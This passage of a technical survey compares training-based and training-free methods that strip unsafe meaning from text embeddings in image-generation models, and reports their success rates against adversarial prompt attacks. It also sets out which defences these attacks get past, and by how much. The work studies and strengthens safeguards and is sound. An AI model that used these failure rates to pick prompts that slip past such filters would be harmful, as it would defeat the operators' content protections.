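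In the phrase "birthday suit", an idiom for nakedness, "suit" scores 0.64, so the module subtracts 3 × 0.64 = 1.92 times the toxic component. In "formal suit", it scores 0.05, so the module subtracts only 0.15 times the component. The scores can differ because the encoder has already mixed the preceding word into the vector for "suit". The cosine similarity to "nude" is 0.61 for "birthday suit" and 0.13 for "formal suit".

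It may seem odd to subtract a component almost twice over. The reason is that the strength factor applies only after training; the training formulas leave it out, which amounts to a strength of 1. Suppose that training works perfectly and moves an unsafe vector x exactly to its harmless counterpart a. Then s · e = x − a, and a strength of 3 gives

x − 3(x − a) = a − 2(x − a)

The vector passes its harmless counterpart and continues for twice the original distance. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the effect of a prompt in much the same way. In Qiu and colleagues' sample pictures, people wear more clothing as the strength increases, which fits this calculation. But the overshoot also produces embeddings unlike the training targets.

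### Training on random words

The training needs no images and no collection of unsafe prompts. It starts from seven pairs of words, one for each I2P category. Each pair consists of a target to remove and an anchor to replace it:

- hateful → loving
- harassed → respected
- violent → peaceful
- harmful → helpful
- nude → dressed
- shocking → soothing
- illegal → legal

A program draws a random number of tokens from the encoder's vocabulary and puts target words in some of the positions. This produces a toxic prompt, which is usually a meaningless string of words. Replacing each target word with its anchor produces the matching anchor prompt. Qiu and colleagues argue that grammar matters little here because image models are largely insensitive to word order, and that random strings place the target words in far more varied contexts than ordinary sentences would.

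The simplest loss makes the cleaned embedding of the toxic prompt match the original embedding of the anchor prompt. This works for the seven target words but trains the network to leave their synonyms unchanged. If a random string contains "topless", which is not on the list, the word appears in both prompts, so the network learns to reproduce its original vector. Each word in the vocabulary comes up often enough for this to matter, roughly 250 times over 10,000 batches of 32 strings if the lengths are evenly spread. With this loss, "topless" received a score of just 0.031.

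The final method therefore cleans the anchor prompt as well and compares the two results:

L_sanitise = ‖S(T₀(p_t)) − S(T₀(p_a))‖²

S is the sanitiser, T₀ the frozen text encoder, p_t the toxic prompt and p_a the anchor prompt. The sanitiser can now clean "topless" in both prompts without a penalty, but the loss doesn't directly reward it for this. It therefore cleans synonyms only because their vectors resemble those of the target words.

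This change removes a safeguard too. The simple loss required every unlisted word to keep its original vector, whereas the new one requires only that the two cleaned embeddings agree. A network that subtracted everything and returned zeros for both prompts would satisfy it perfectly. Qiu and colleagues prevent this with a benign loss, which keeps ordinary captions close to their original embeddings:

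L = L_sanitise + λ · ‖S(T₀(p_b)) − T₀(p_b)‖²

Here p_b is a caption from COCO's training set and λ is 0.01.

### What each part of the training contributes

Qiu and colleagues tested variants of the training on three sets of adversarial prompts, each named after the attack that produced it. The MMA-Diffusion prompts contain no sensitive words, so they test whether the sanitiser detects unsafe meaning beyond its word list. The first three columns of figures give erasure rates in per cent, and the last two give results for images generated from COCO captions.

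| Training | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final method (λ = 0.01) | 90.9 | 99.1 | 85.2 | 31.00 | 24.56 |
| Anchor prompt not cleaned | 79.7 | 99.0 | 57.3 | 31.23 | 25.06 |
| No benign loss (λ = 0) | 93.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 27.07 | 29.10 |
| Weaker benign loss (λ = 0.001) | 85.9 | 99.0 | 90.1 | 30.67 | 25.05 |
| Stronger benign loss (λ = 0.1) | 79.9 | 99.0 | 48.0 | 31.25 | 24.42 |
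| Sentences instead of random words | 78.7 | 64.2 | 48.4 | 31.23 | 25.08 |

Cleaning the anchor prompt matters most on MMA-Diffusion, where it raises the erasure rate from 57.3% to 85.2%. Removing the benign loss raises that rate further, to 96.1%, but lowers the CLIPScore from 31.00 to 27.07, so ordinary images match their prompts much less well. Setting the loss's weight, λ, to ten times its default protects ordinary captions slightly better but nearly halves the erasure rate. This weight therefore controls how far the cleaning spreads beyond the seven listed words.

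On SneakyPrompt, the rate goes from 93.5% to 85.9%, then 90.9%, then 79.9% as λ increases. The rise from 85.9% to 90.9% has no obvious cause, so a difference of about five points on this set may be due to chance.

The comparison between random words and sentences is harder to interpret because the training data differs in amount as well as style. The sentence version used 50,000 sentences containing the target words, written by a language model, whereas the random method generates new strings throughout training. Prompts found by automated search also tend to look like random strings, which may be why the sentence-trained version did much worse on Ring-A-Bell.

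### Results, and a less favourable retest

On I2P, the revised Embedding Sanitizer had an average erasure rate of 74.8% across the seven categories, compared with 56.5% for a negative prompt and 42.3% for Safe-CLIP. The rate for sexual content was 90.2%, which leaves an average of about 72% for the other six categories. The figure for sexual content is more trustworthy because Qiu and colleagues measured the other six with Q16, a less reliable detector.

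The average over the three adversarial sets was 91.7%. The FID on COCO was 24.56, slightly better than the unprotected model's 25.15, and the CLIPScore was 31.00 against 31.31. The sanitiser therefore seems to do little damage to ordinary images, but its benign loss also used COCO captions during training. The sanitiser in the paper's first version erased more (81.9% on I2P and 95.0% on the adversarial sets), but had a lower CLIPScore of 30.22 and a higher FID of 26.12.

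The revised sanitiser did worse than SafeGen on MMA-Diffusion, where SafeGen removed 94.5% of detections and Embedding Sanitizer removed 85.2%. SafeGen is a weight edit that trains the denoiser's self-attention layers to blur explicit content. Its training doesn't depend on the wording of prompts, which should help when a prompt contains no sensitive words.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRedir*, later tested many of the same methods on MMA-Diffusion and found exactly the reverse order.

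| Method | Erasure rate, Qiu and colleagues (higher is better) | ASR, Liu and colleagues (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGen | 94.5% | 27.37% |
| Embedding Sanitizer | 85.2% | 15.83% |
| Safe-CLIP | 79.9% | 14.87% |
| ESD | 76.0% | 5.87% |

Different set-ups probably explain much of this. Qiu and colleagues had ESD erase eleven concepts at once, while Liu and colleagues tested methods on nudity alone, which is an easier task for ESD. The two teams also used different detectors, and one may flag a blurred SafeGen image as explicit when the other doesn't. Finally, a method that removes only some of the nudity from every image does better on erasure rate than on ASR.

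The teams agree more closely about I2P. In the newer test, 6.57% of prompts still produced nudity with Embedding Sanitizer, compared with 11.5% for ESD, 26.76% for Safe-CLIP and 35.68% for SafeGen. But AdvUnlearn, which Qiu and colleagues did not include, had lower rates than all four on both prompt sets (1.88% on I2P and 1.03% on MMA-Diffusion). There is fairly good evidence that Embedding Sanitizer beats the older methods on ordinary unsafe prompts, but the claim that it is the most robust of them does not hold up.

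Liu and colleagues also checked whether the harmless part of an unsafe prompt survives, using the original model's images for a matching harmless prompt as the reference. Embedding Sanitizer had the best LPIPS of twelve methods (0.21), so its images looked most like the reference. But its CLIPScore differed from the reference by 11.8%, the third-largest gap. This may be because the overshoot at strength 3 keeps the general look of a scene but pushes parts of its meaning too far.

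Because the sanitiser is a separate module, operators can combine it with other safeguards. With ESD, the average erasure rate on the adversarial sets rose to 97.7%, but the CLIPScore fell to 28.85. With SafeGen, the erasure rate on MMA-Diffusion was 93.8%, no better than with SafeGen alone. With Safe-CLIP, the rate on SneakyPrompt fell from 90.9% to 85.2%, perhaps because the sanitiser had learned to clean the original encoder's vectors and Safe-CLIP produces different ones. The sanitiser works unchanged with SD v1.1 to v1.5, which share an encoder.

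### Do the scores explain anything?

Qiu and colleagues present the token scores as an explanation that shows an operator which words in a prompt lead to unsafe images. Several examples support this. Two synonyms outside the training list scored 0.90 and 0.44, and a term for an adult-film performer, which suggests nudity without mentioning it, scored 0.30.

The score of 0.62 for "person" beside "nude" is harder to interpret. It is wrong for the word itself, which is harmless, but probably right for the vector, which has absorbed some of the meaning of "nude". The same is true of "suit" in "birthday suit".

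Changing the word order would test this reading. If "person" came before "nude", the encoder's mask would keep nudity out of the vector for "person", and its score should drop. If the score stayed high, the sanitiser would be reacting to the words around "person", whether or not the vector needed cleaning.

The training also does not define what a score means, because the loss depends only on the product s · e. A score of 0.3 with a toxic component twice as long has the same effect as a score of 0.6 with the original component. The loss would even allow the network to give every token a score near 1 and make the components of harmless tokens tiny, although the examples show that it did not do this. An operator can therefore measure how much the module changed a token by the length of α · s · e, which accounts for both the score and the component. To find out whether the word caused the harm,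 the operator would need to generate a new image without it.

SafeRedir, Liu and colleagues' own method, gives its network explicit answers to learn from. It uses 600 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts that describe the same scene, half of them with adversarial wording. For each pair, the token at position i counts as sensitive if its two vectors differ enough:

mᵢ = 1 if 1 − cos(safeᵢ, unsafeᵢ) > 0.2, otherwise 0

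A network learns to predict this mask, along with a direction and a strength for each token. The mask has a definite meaning, but it may not single out the harmful word. In one training pair, "naked" becomes "well-clothed", which takes up more tokens and shifts every later word to a new position. A comparison by position would then match "woman" with a piece of "well-clothed". Embedding Sanitizer avoids this problem by swapping one token for another.

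SafeRedir had lower attack success rates than Embedding Sanitizer on I2P (0.70%) and MMA-Diffusion (1.73%). We can't attribute this to the mask alone, because SafeRedir was also trained on adversarial prompts and uses the unfinished image during generation.

### One strength for every kind of harm

Qiu and colleagues tried values of the strength α from 0 to 4.5 and found that erasure tended to improve as α rose, while image quality and the match with the prompt declined slightly. They acknowledge one limitation, which is that α applies to all seven categories at once. For example, a service for medical illustrators that wanted to allow more nudity would also have to allow more violence and hate.

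The token scores do not solve this because they indicate how strongly to clean a token, but not which kind of harm the sanitiser detected. Using a different strength for each category of harm would require either separate components for each category or a classifier that identifies the category first. *InGuard* (2026), a projection method, uses such a classifier and adjusts its settings to the predicted risk.

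Even within one category, a single strength may suit some prompts badly. While designing SafeRedir, Liu and colleagues tried fixed strengths for removing nudity. Raising the strength from 1.5 to 3 on their scale increased successful removal from 88.0% to 99.9% but worsened the FID from 107 to 201. The best strength also varied widely between prompts, so their final method predicts a strength for each token.

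### Moving the sanitiser into the encoder

To make the protection harder to delete, Qiu and colleagues tried distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. They trained the text encoder so that its output for any prompt matched what the original encoder and the sanitiser would produce together:

L = ‖T(p) − S(T₀(p))‖²

T is the encoder being trained, and the prompts p include both toxic and clean ones. This method tunes the encoder towards targets from the sanitiser and needs no extra module when the model runs.

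The distilled encoder had an average erasure rate of 81.2% on the three adversarial sets, compared with 91.7% for the separate module, so the share of unsafe detections that remained more than doubled, from 8.3% to 18.8%. Its CLIPScore (30.79) and FID (25.62) were also slightly worse. Some loss is normal in distillation, but the cleaning strength may also have contributed. The paper's formula for the targets doesn't include the strength α, so the encoder may have learned the milder cleaning of strength 1. Distillation fixes the targets' strength in the encoder's parameters, so the operator can no longer adjust it for each request.

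### PromptSafe: a learned vector behind a gate

Instead of subtracting something from each token, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, add learned vectors in front of the prompt. They train one vector for each of four categories: sexual, violent, political and disturbing content. A separate classifier, the gate, estimates how harmful the prompt is and scales the vectors accordingly:

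E′(p) = [γ · v ; E(p)]

E(p) is the embedding of the prompt, v is a learned vector, and γ is the gate's score from 0 to 1. A harmful prompt receives v at nearly full strength, while a harmless one receives almost none of it.

The training data consists of 572 pairs of text prompts. GPT-4o rewrote each unsafe prompt as a safe one, and Jing and colleagues kept the pair only if the two prompts had similar CLIP embeddings and the safe version produced a safe image. Like AdvUnlearn, the method then trains through the frozen denoiser. For each pair, the denoiser predicts noise for the unsafe prompt (ε_m) and the safe one (ε_s), and again for each prompt with the vector in front (ε̃_m and ε̃_s). The loss is

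L = λ · max(0, ‖ε̃_m − ε_s‖² − ‖ε̃_m − ε_m‖² + M) + (1 − λ) · ‖ε̃_s − ε_s‖²

The first term makes the protected unsafe prompt behave more like its safe version than like the original unsafe prompt, by at least a margin M. The second term keeps the vector from changing the effect of a safe prompt. The denoiser starts from random noise, so the method needs no training images.

With PromptSafe, an average of 2.36% of images were unsafe across the four categories, compared with 38.19% for unprotected SD v1.4 and 6.22% for PromptGuard. PromptGuard is an earlier method that learns such vectors from edited images and has no gate. The percentages are consistent with 201 images per category, which would mean 19 unsafe images in total for PromptSafe and 50 for PromptGuard. On MMA-Diffusion, PromptSafe reduced the share of unsafe images from 88.0% to 1.5%. This looks better than Embedding Sanitizer's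 results on the same set, but the comparison is only suggestive because the detectors differ.

### What the gate does for harmless prompts

PromptSafe's CLIPScore on harmless captions was 26.30, close to the original model's 26.56. This is mainly due to the gate, because the score fell to 22.55 when Jing and colleagues removed it. The learned vectors are therefore quite destructive on their own, and the gate has to recognise harmless prompts to protect them.

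The gate classified 93% of harmless prompts correctly and gave them an average score of 0.07, which is consistent with most scoring close to 0 and about one in fourteen scoring close to 1. Full-strength vectors lower CLIPScore by about four points, so applying them to 7% of prompts would lower the average by 0.28, very near the measured loss of 0.26. If the scores do split this way, PromptSafe leaves most harmless prompts almost intact but seriously distorts a few, which the average loss hides.

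The gate's training data also included captions from COCO's 2017 validation set, the source of the test captions. On two other sets of harmless prompts, CLIPScore fell by 0.65 and 0.44 points, so the gate probably makes more mistakes on text less like its training data.

Jing and colleagues tested an attack that alters the pooled embedding the gate uses as input, which a user who can only type prompts cannot do. In this experiment, which used a version trained for less time, the share of unsafe images rose from 6.25% to 11.00%. The gate's accuracy on harmful prompts fell from 99.13% to 69.63%, and the CLIPScore on harmless prompts fell from 26.10 to 24.59. The experiment still shows that errors in the gate harm both safety and image quality.

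Removing the gate also increased the share of unsafe images. Harmful prompts already had an average score of 0.99, so removing the gate should barely change how they are treated, and the increase needs another explanation.

A score of 0 does not quite restore the original model either, because a vector of zeros still occupies a place in the sequence. If it sits beside the encoder's output, as in the formula, it takes a small share of the denoiser's attention and contributes nothing. If it goes into the encoder's input, as the description of the training suggests, it shifts the prompt's words to later positions. *CGCE* (2025) uses a hard gate instead. When its classifier's score does not exceed a threshold, the denoiser receives the original embedding; otherwise, the method adjusts the embedding step by step until the score falls. SafeRedir also changes the embedding only after a detection.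 A hard gate leaves harmless prompts unchanged when they pass, along with any harmful prompts that the classifier misses. Embedding Sanitizer has no gate, so it can still partly clean a prompt that a classifier would have let through.

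## Can unsafe meaning be projected out of an embedding without training?

SAFREE removes unsafe meaning from an embedding without training, using only a list of unsafe words and some linear algebra. It treats unsafe meaning as a set of directions in embedding space and removes those directions from suspicious tokens. An operator can change the list at any time, for example by adding an artist's name, without retraining. Embedding Sanitizer and PromptSafe, by contrast, learn from examples what to change in an embedding.

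### Finding the unsafe tokens

The operator starts with a few unsafe terms, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The text encoder turns each term into a vector, and SAFREE places these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix C. The toxic subspace contains every weighted sum of the columns. The matrix

P_C = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

projects any vector onto this subspace. Subtracting the projection from the vector leaves its non-toxic part.

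SAFREE then leaves out each token of the prompt in turn, averages the vectors of the remaining tokens, and measures the length of the average's non-toxic part:

dᵢ = ‖p̄ᵢ − P_C p̄ᵢ‖

Here p̄ᵢ is the average without token i. If dᵢ is unusually large, token i was probably pulling the prompt towards the toxic subspace. SAFREE flags the token if dᵢ is more than 1% above the mean for the other tokens.

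Suppose there are only two dimensions, the first toxic and the second harmless, and the prompt has three tokens: a = (0, 1), person = (0.2, 1) and nude = (1, 0.2).

| Token left out | Average of the other two | Length of the non-toxic part |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| person | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| nude | (0.1, 1.0) | 1.0 |

The value for "nude" is 1.0, above its threshold of 1.01 × 0.6 = 0.606. The other two tokens each have a value of 0.6, below their threshold of 1.01 × 0.8 = 0.808. SAFREE therefore flags only "nude".

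The lengths in the last column depend only on the harmless coordinates. The test flags "nude" because the three vectors are about equally long, so one with a large toxic part must have a small harmless part. If "nude" were (1, 1), all three lengths would be 1.0 and SAFREE would flag nothing. Toxic tokens are also harder to detect in long prompts, because each token contributes less to the average. If every other token is at (0, 1), SAFREE misses a token at (0.8, 0.6) when the prompt has more than 41 tokens.

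### Cleaning the flagged tokens

SAFREE replaces the vector p of a flagged token with

p′ = P_in (p − P_C p)

The bracket removes the toxic part. P_in then projects the result onto the span of the prompt's token vectors, which is meant to keep the cleaned vector compatible with the rest of the prompt. In the example, the tokens span the whole plane, so P_in changes nothing and "nude" becomes (0, 0.2). "Person" keeps its toxic coordinate of 0.2 because SAFREE did not flag it.

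In a real prompt, the second projection can partly undo the first. It puts the cleaned vector back in the space spanned by the prompt's vectors, but the result may no longer be at right angles to the toxic subspace. The prompt has at most 77 vectors in 768 dimensions, so a toxic direction usually lies only partly inside that space. If there is one toxic direction and 60% of its squared length lies inside, the cleaned token keeps 40% of its toxic component.

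SAFREE also decides how long to use the cleaned embedding. The number of denoising steps is

t′ = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj))

rounded to a whole number, where p is now the whole prompt embedding and p_proj is the same embedding with every token projected. The idea is to filter for longer when the projection changes the prompt more. But the cosine can't be negative here, so the formula always gives five, six or seven steps, even for a prompt with nothing to remove. For the remaining steps, the denoiser receives the original prompt. If the cleaned embedding comes first, which seems likely, it acts while the layout of the picture is forming, and that could explain why so few steps are enough to remove nudity.

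The last part of SAFREE, latent re-attention, acts on the image latents rather than the text. It uses a Fourier transform to separate broad shapes from fine detail in the denoiser's features for the original and cleaned prompts. Where the cleaned prompt produces stronger broad features than the original, SAFREE weakens them.

### What SAFREE achieves

Yoon and colleagues tested nudity removal on SD v1.4 with I2P and four sets of adversarial prompts, including one from an attack called P4D. The first five columns of figures give attack success rates in per cent. FID compares each method's images for COCO captions with those from the original model. SLD-Max is the strongest setting of SLD.

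| Method | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 | 17.8 | 98.7 | 83.1 | 95.7 | 69.7 | – | 31.3 |
| SLD-Max | 11.5 | 74.2 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 47.9 | 50.5 | 28.5 |
| UCE | 10.3 | 66.7 | 33.1 | 86.7 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| RECE | 6.4 | 38.1 | 13.4 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 37.6 | 30.9 |
| MACE | 2.3 | 14.6 | 7.6 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
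| SAFREE | 3.4 | 38.4 | 11.4 | 58.5 | 28.2 | 36.4 | 31.1 |

Neither SAFREE nor SLD-Max changes any weights, but SAFREE does much better on both safety and quality. It's roughly level with RECE on three of the five sets and ahead on the other two. MACE is safer than SAFREE on all five but changes ordinary pictures more. On MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts contain no sensitive words, SAFREE lets through more than half the attacks.

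In an ablation of SAFREE, Yoon and colleagues replaced the flagged tokens with empty ones instead of projecting them, and 51.2% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still succeeded. Much of the unsafe meaning must therefore have been in tokens that SAFREE had not flagged. Projecting the flagged tokens raised the success rate to 59.7% but slightly improved image quality, with an FID of 36.5 instead of 37.6. Limiting the number of steps and adding latent re-attention then made almost no difference, with the full method at 58.5%. On P4D, re-attention lowered the success rate from 46.1% to 38.4%, so part of SAFREE's protection there comes from the image side.

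SAFREE also removes artists' styles. With Van Gogh on the list, GPT-4o recognised his style in 35% of the pictures meant to show it, down from 95%. It also recognised the other four artists' styles less often, in 85% of pictures, down from 95%. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that SAFREE can fail when a prompt only implies something unsafe. In *InGuard*'s tests on five newer models, SAFREE made 21% to 58% of the unsafe images safe.

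### Is there a single toxic subspace?

SAFREE assumes that a short list of words can define the directions of unsafe meaning. As evidence, Yoon and colleagues show that Ring-A-Bell prompts lie closer to the nudity subspace than COCO captions do. But Ring-A-Bell builds its prompts from an embedding of the harmful concept, so we would expect them to lie near that subspace.

In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) tested the assumption more thoroughly. They had a language model write 30 terms for each of I2P's seven categories and embedded all 210 with SD v1.4's text encoder. They argue that a useful toxic subspace must capture unsafe terms beyond those used to build it (coverage), and that removing it must leave harmless terms unaffected (selectivity).

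Their first test of coverage compared subspaces built from different samples of the same category's terms. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the average overlap was 0.34 for samples of five terms and 0.56 for samples of ten. Two operators who each wrote a short list for violence would therefore get noticeably different subspaces. Harmless categories gave similar figures (0.37 and 0.62), so the low overlap comes from the short lists and isn't specific to unsafe words. Longer lists should produce more consistent subspaces.

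The unsafe categories also have little in common, which a longer list would not fix. Two unsafe categories overlapped by 0.028 on average, close to the 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories, while related groups of dog breeds overlapped by 0.076. When Park and colleagues built a subspace from six unsafe categories and tested it on the seventh, it captured far less of the new category than of the other six. Adding dimensions did not close the gap.

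They also calculated how many directions the unsafe terms occupy, using the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the share of the terms' total variation that lies along direction j. If all the variation lay along one direction, the result would be 1. For a single category it was around 22, and for all seven together it was 187. The two figures don't quite fit, since under this formula seven groups of 22 could reach at most about 160. Either total is still a large part of the 768 dimensions, so removing all of these directions would probably damage much else.

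However, the effective rank is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on the length of the list. After centring, 210 terms can span at most 209 dimensions, and a list of 210 varied harmless terms might have an effective rank almost as high. Park and colleagues don't report that comparison. The held-out category test is more convincing because it directly measures what a subspace misses.

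### Harmless neighbours

To test selectivity, Park and colleagues collected 150 harmless terms from subjects close to unsafe ones: medical emergencies, combat sports, historical conflict, action films, and hunting and butchery. They trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary harmless ones, such as "mountain" and "bread". It recognised 94.5% of the unsafe terms held back for testing. It wrongly classed 3.4% of the ordinary terms as unsafe, and 27.0% of the harmless terms from subjects close to unsafe ones.

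The classifier had not seen any neighbouring terms during training, and including them might have prevented some of these mistakes. Others are unavoidable, because "bleeding" is on both the self-harm and medical lists, and "skinning" is on both the shocking and butchery lists. No boundary can put the same word on both sides, and only the rest of the prompt can show which meaning applies.

When Park and colleagues removed a pooled toxic subspace from each term's embedding, unsafe terms changed most, neighbouring terms less, and ordinary terms least. Larger subspaces damaged neighbouring terms more and began to affect ordinary ones. Adding dimensions to improve coverage therefore makes the projection less selective.

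This argument applies only partly to SAFREE. The analysis pools all seven categories and projects every embedding, whereas SAFREE's main experiments removed only nudity and projected only the flagged tokens. The strongest results, on the differences between categories, are a good reason not to use one subspace for all harms, but they don't rule out a separate subspace for each. The findings about short lists and harmless neighbours apply more directly, since an operator who filters only violence still has to decide how to treat prompts about boxing.

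### CALM: moving towards a safe counterpart

Park and colleagues' method, CALM, works in three stages. It uses 210 pairs of terms, each matching an unsafe term with a harmless counterpart, such as "riot" with "protest" or "shooting" with "photography".

The first stage, routing, decides which categories are relevant to the prompt. For each pair, CALM compares the prompt's pooled embedding x with the unsafe term u and the safe term b:

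m = cos(x, u) − cos(x, b)

A positive m means the prompt is closer to the unsafe term. CALM combines the values of m in each category into one score that depends mostly on the highest values. It then selects up to three categories with positive scores. If no category has a positive score, it leaves the prompt unchanged.

The second stage corrects the text. Each selected category has a direction q, which is the average difference between its unsafe and safe terms, scaled to length 1. CALM requires every token vector h to lie slightly on the safe side. If a token violates this condition, CALM moves it by the shortest distance that satisfies it. With one category selected, the corrected vector is

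h′ = h − (q · h + 0.05‖h‖) q

In the two-dimensional example, q would be (1, 0). "Nude" would move to about (−0.05, 0.2) and "person" to about (−0.05, 1), so "person" would lose the toxic meaning that SAFREE left in it. But "a" would also move, from (0, 1) to (−0.05, 1), because a neutral token isn't far enough on the safe side to stay unchanged. So once routing selects a category, the correction can slightly change many harmless words.

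The pairs matter less than CALM's design suggests. An average of differences equals the difference between two averages, so q would not change if "riot" were paired with "photography" instead, and the pairing affects only the routing. CALM also has just one direction for each category, though the analysis behind it found about 22. If its text correction works well, a likely reason is that it acts on nearly every token.

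The third stage acts during the first 30% of the denoising steps. For each selected category, the denoiser predicts the noise once for the unsafe terms and once for the safe ones. The difference between the two predictions gives an unsafe direction in the space of noise predictions. CALM subtracts the part of the prompt's effect that points in this direction. This stage is closer to SLD than to a text-side method.

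### CALM against SAFREE

Park and colleagues compared the methods on SD v1.4. The first three numeric columns are attack success rates in per cent, and the last two come from 10,000 COCO images. A different team developed STG, a method that checks the unfinished image.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 | 79.7 | 80.2 | 96.2 | 24.53 | 0.312 |
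| UCE | 11.4 | 26.5 | 41.4 | 25.29 | 0.303 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 28.4 | 60.3 | 26.44 | 0.308 |
| STG | 45.6 | 53.5 | 84.6 | 21.74 | 0.306 |
| CALM | 7.6 | 17.6 | 18.2 | 24.68 | 0.309 |

CALM was safer than SAFREE on all three sets, with the biggest difference on MMA-Diffusion. SAFREE's rates on MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiffAtk are within two percentage points of those in its own paper, which suggests the comparison was fair to SAFREE. CALM's CLIPScore is slightly below the original model's, so routing must have selected a category for at least some harmless captions. The comparison leaves out AdvUnlearn, which had a much lower rate on MMA-Diffusion in Liu and colleagues' tests.

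CALM also covers other kinds of harm. On 379 I2P prompts, a vision-language model judged 15.9% of CALM's images unsafe, averaged across categories, compared with 37.8% without protection. On ViSU's twenty kinds of content, the rate was 11.5% for CALM, 20.5% for SAFREE and 9.0% for Safe-CLIP, which was trained on ViSU. Each of these three rates comes from 200 images, so CALM and Safe-CLIP differ by only five images.

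CALM still depends somewhat on its word list. When Park and colleagues had two other language models write the pairs, the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell fell from 7.6% to 3.8% and 1.0%. On MMA-Diffusion, it was 12.2% with one new list and 21.3% with the other. All of these rates are well below SAFREE's, so CALM's advantage over SAFREE does not depend on one particular list.

### How much can the text correction do alone?

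An ablation tested CALM's two corrections separately, using three trials of 30 harmful prompts. The average attack success rate was 6.7% for the full method, 10.0% with only the text correction and 28.9% with only the correction during denoising. A single pooled projection reached 45.6%. The difference between the full method and the text correction alone is one prompt in 30, which is too small to be reliable. There is clearer evidence that the text correction contributes more than the correction during denoising.

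Tan, Wang and Wang (2026), in *DTVI*, combine a text correction with an image-side one. For the text correction, they fit a linear classifier to unsafe prompts to find a direction for each of seven categories. They subtract these directions from every token vector of every prompt, instead of picking out a few tokens, because unsafe meaning spreads between tokens. They then shift the embedding by the average difference between safe and unsafe prompts. The image-side correction weakens unsafe features in the denoiser's cross-attention layers.

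The first three numeric columns of the table show the percentage of the original model's unsafe images that the method removed, so higher is better.

| Part in use | I2P, sexual | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 80.0 | 55.6 | 27.0 | 19.30 |
| Image features only | 74.0 | 90.0 | 68.8 | 12.66 |
| Both | 94.7 | 97.5 | 86.7 | 20.54 |

The text correction did slightly better than the image-side one on ordinary unsafe prompts but far worse on adversarial prompts, and it changed harmless pictures more. The results may differ from CALM's because Tan and colleagues limit the total change to 10% of the embedding's size. When they varied this limit in the full method, the removal rate ranged from 68.4% to 92.9% and the FID from 15.4 to 27.7. A looser limit might therefore have made the text correction much safer, but with worse results on harmless prompts. CALM can make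 larger changes because its routing leaves some prompts alone.

### STG: checking the unfinished image

All these text corrections judge a prompt by its words, but other methods look at the image. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) subtracts a scaled concept direction from the prompt embedding, generates an image, and starts again with a stronger correction if the concept is still visible. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces STG, which makes its corrections before the image is finished.

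At any denoising step, the predicted noise makes it possible to estimate the final image. STG gives this estimate, x̂₀, a safety score g and adjusts the prompt embedding c to raise the score:

c ← c + ρ · ∇_c g(x̂₀)

The gradient ∇_c g is the direction in which a small change to the embedding improves the score g fastest, and ρ sets the size of the change. The denoiser then continues with the new embedding. For nudity, g is the negative sum of NudeNet's confidence scores. For violence, it's the negative CLIP similarity between the picture and a description of violence. STG needs no list of unsafe words for nudity, and it can respond to a prompt that only implies something unsafe. But it can't suppress anything that its scoring model doesn't recognise.

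Na and colleagues also used the same score to guide the noisy picture directly, without going through the text, and found that this harmed ordinary images more than changing the embedding did. On COCO captions, changing the picture gave an FID of 26.90 and a CLIPScore of 29.97, changing the embedding gave 22.00 and 31.14, and the original model scored 23.22 and 31.96. They attribute the difference to the safety score being only a rough stand-in for the probability that an image is safe. Direct changes can therefore push the picture towards anything that scores well, including images the denoiser would almost never produce. A change to the embedding affects the picture only through the denoiser, which keeps the result closer to what the model normally produces.

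STG also removed Van Gogh's style better than SAFREE in these tests. GPT-4o recognised his style in 30% of pictures with STG and 45% with SAFREE. It recognised other artists' styles in 85% with STG and 75% with SAFREE.

Na and colleagues' results on nudity conflict with those in Park and colleagues' CALM paper. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, Na and colleagues measured defence success rates of 79% to 92% for STG, depending on its settings, and 36% for SAFREE. These correspond to attack success rates of 8% to 21% and 64%. In the CALM paper, SAFREE was safer, with an attack success rate of 27.8% compared with 45.6% for STG. Both teams used SD v1.4 and NudeNet, but they used different prompts from Ring-A-Bell and may have chosen different settings for STG. The tests don't establish which method is safer.

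NudeNet is also a poor way to evaluate STG, because STG uses NudeNet's scores to guide image generation. An image can pass the detector and still show nudity that it misses. Na and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with a different classifier.

### SafeGuider: dropping words

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) first decides whether a prompt is unsafe and then looks for a safer version of it. To make that decision, it uses a small three-layer classifier trained on the end-marker vector, which summarises the whole prompt. The training data was about 80% of a set of 19,860 prompts, 9,275 of them harmless. The method therefore requires some training, but the text encoder and the denoiser stay frozen.

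If the classifier gives a prompt a safety score above 0.5, the embedding goes to the denoiser unchanged. Otherwise, SafeGuider removes each token in turn to see how much the score improves, then uses beam search to find a good combination of tokens to drop. The search keeps the six most promising shortened prompts at each stage and tries to shorten them further, for up to 25 stages. The final prompt must have a safety score of at least 0.8, and its embedding at the end marker must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original's.

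Both SafeGuider and SAFREE test tokens by leaving them out, but SAFREE does so after encoding, when a word's meaning has already spread to other rows of the embedding. SafeGuider drops the word before encoding, which prevents this. The denoiser is also more likely to handle the result well than a projected vector, because the result is the embedding of an actual token sequence. However, SafeGuider can only delete words, so it can't turn "nude" into "dressed".

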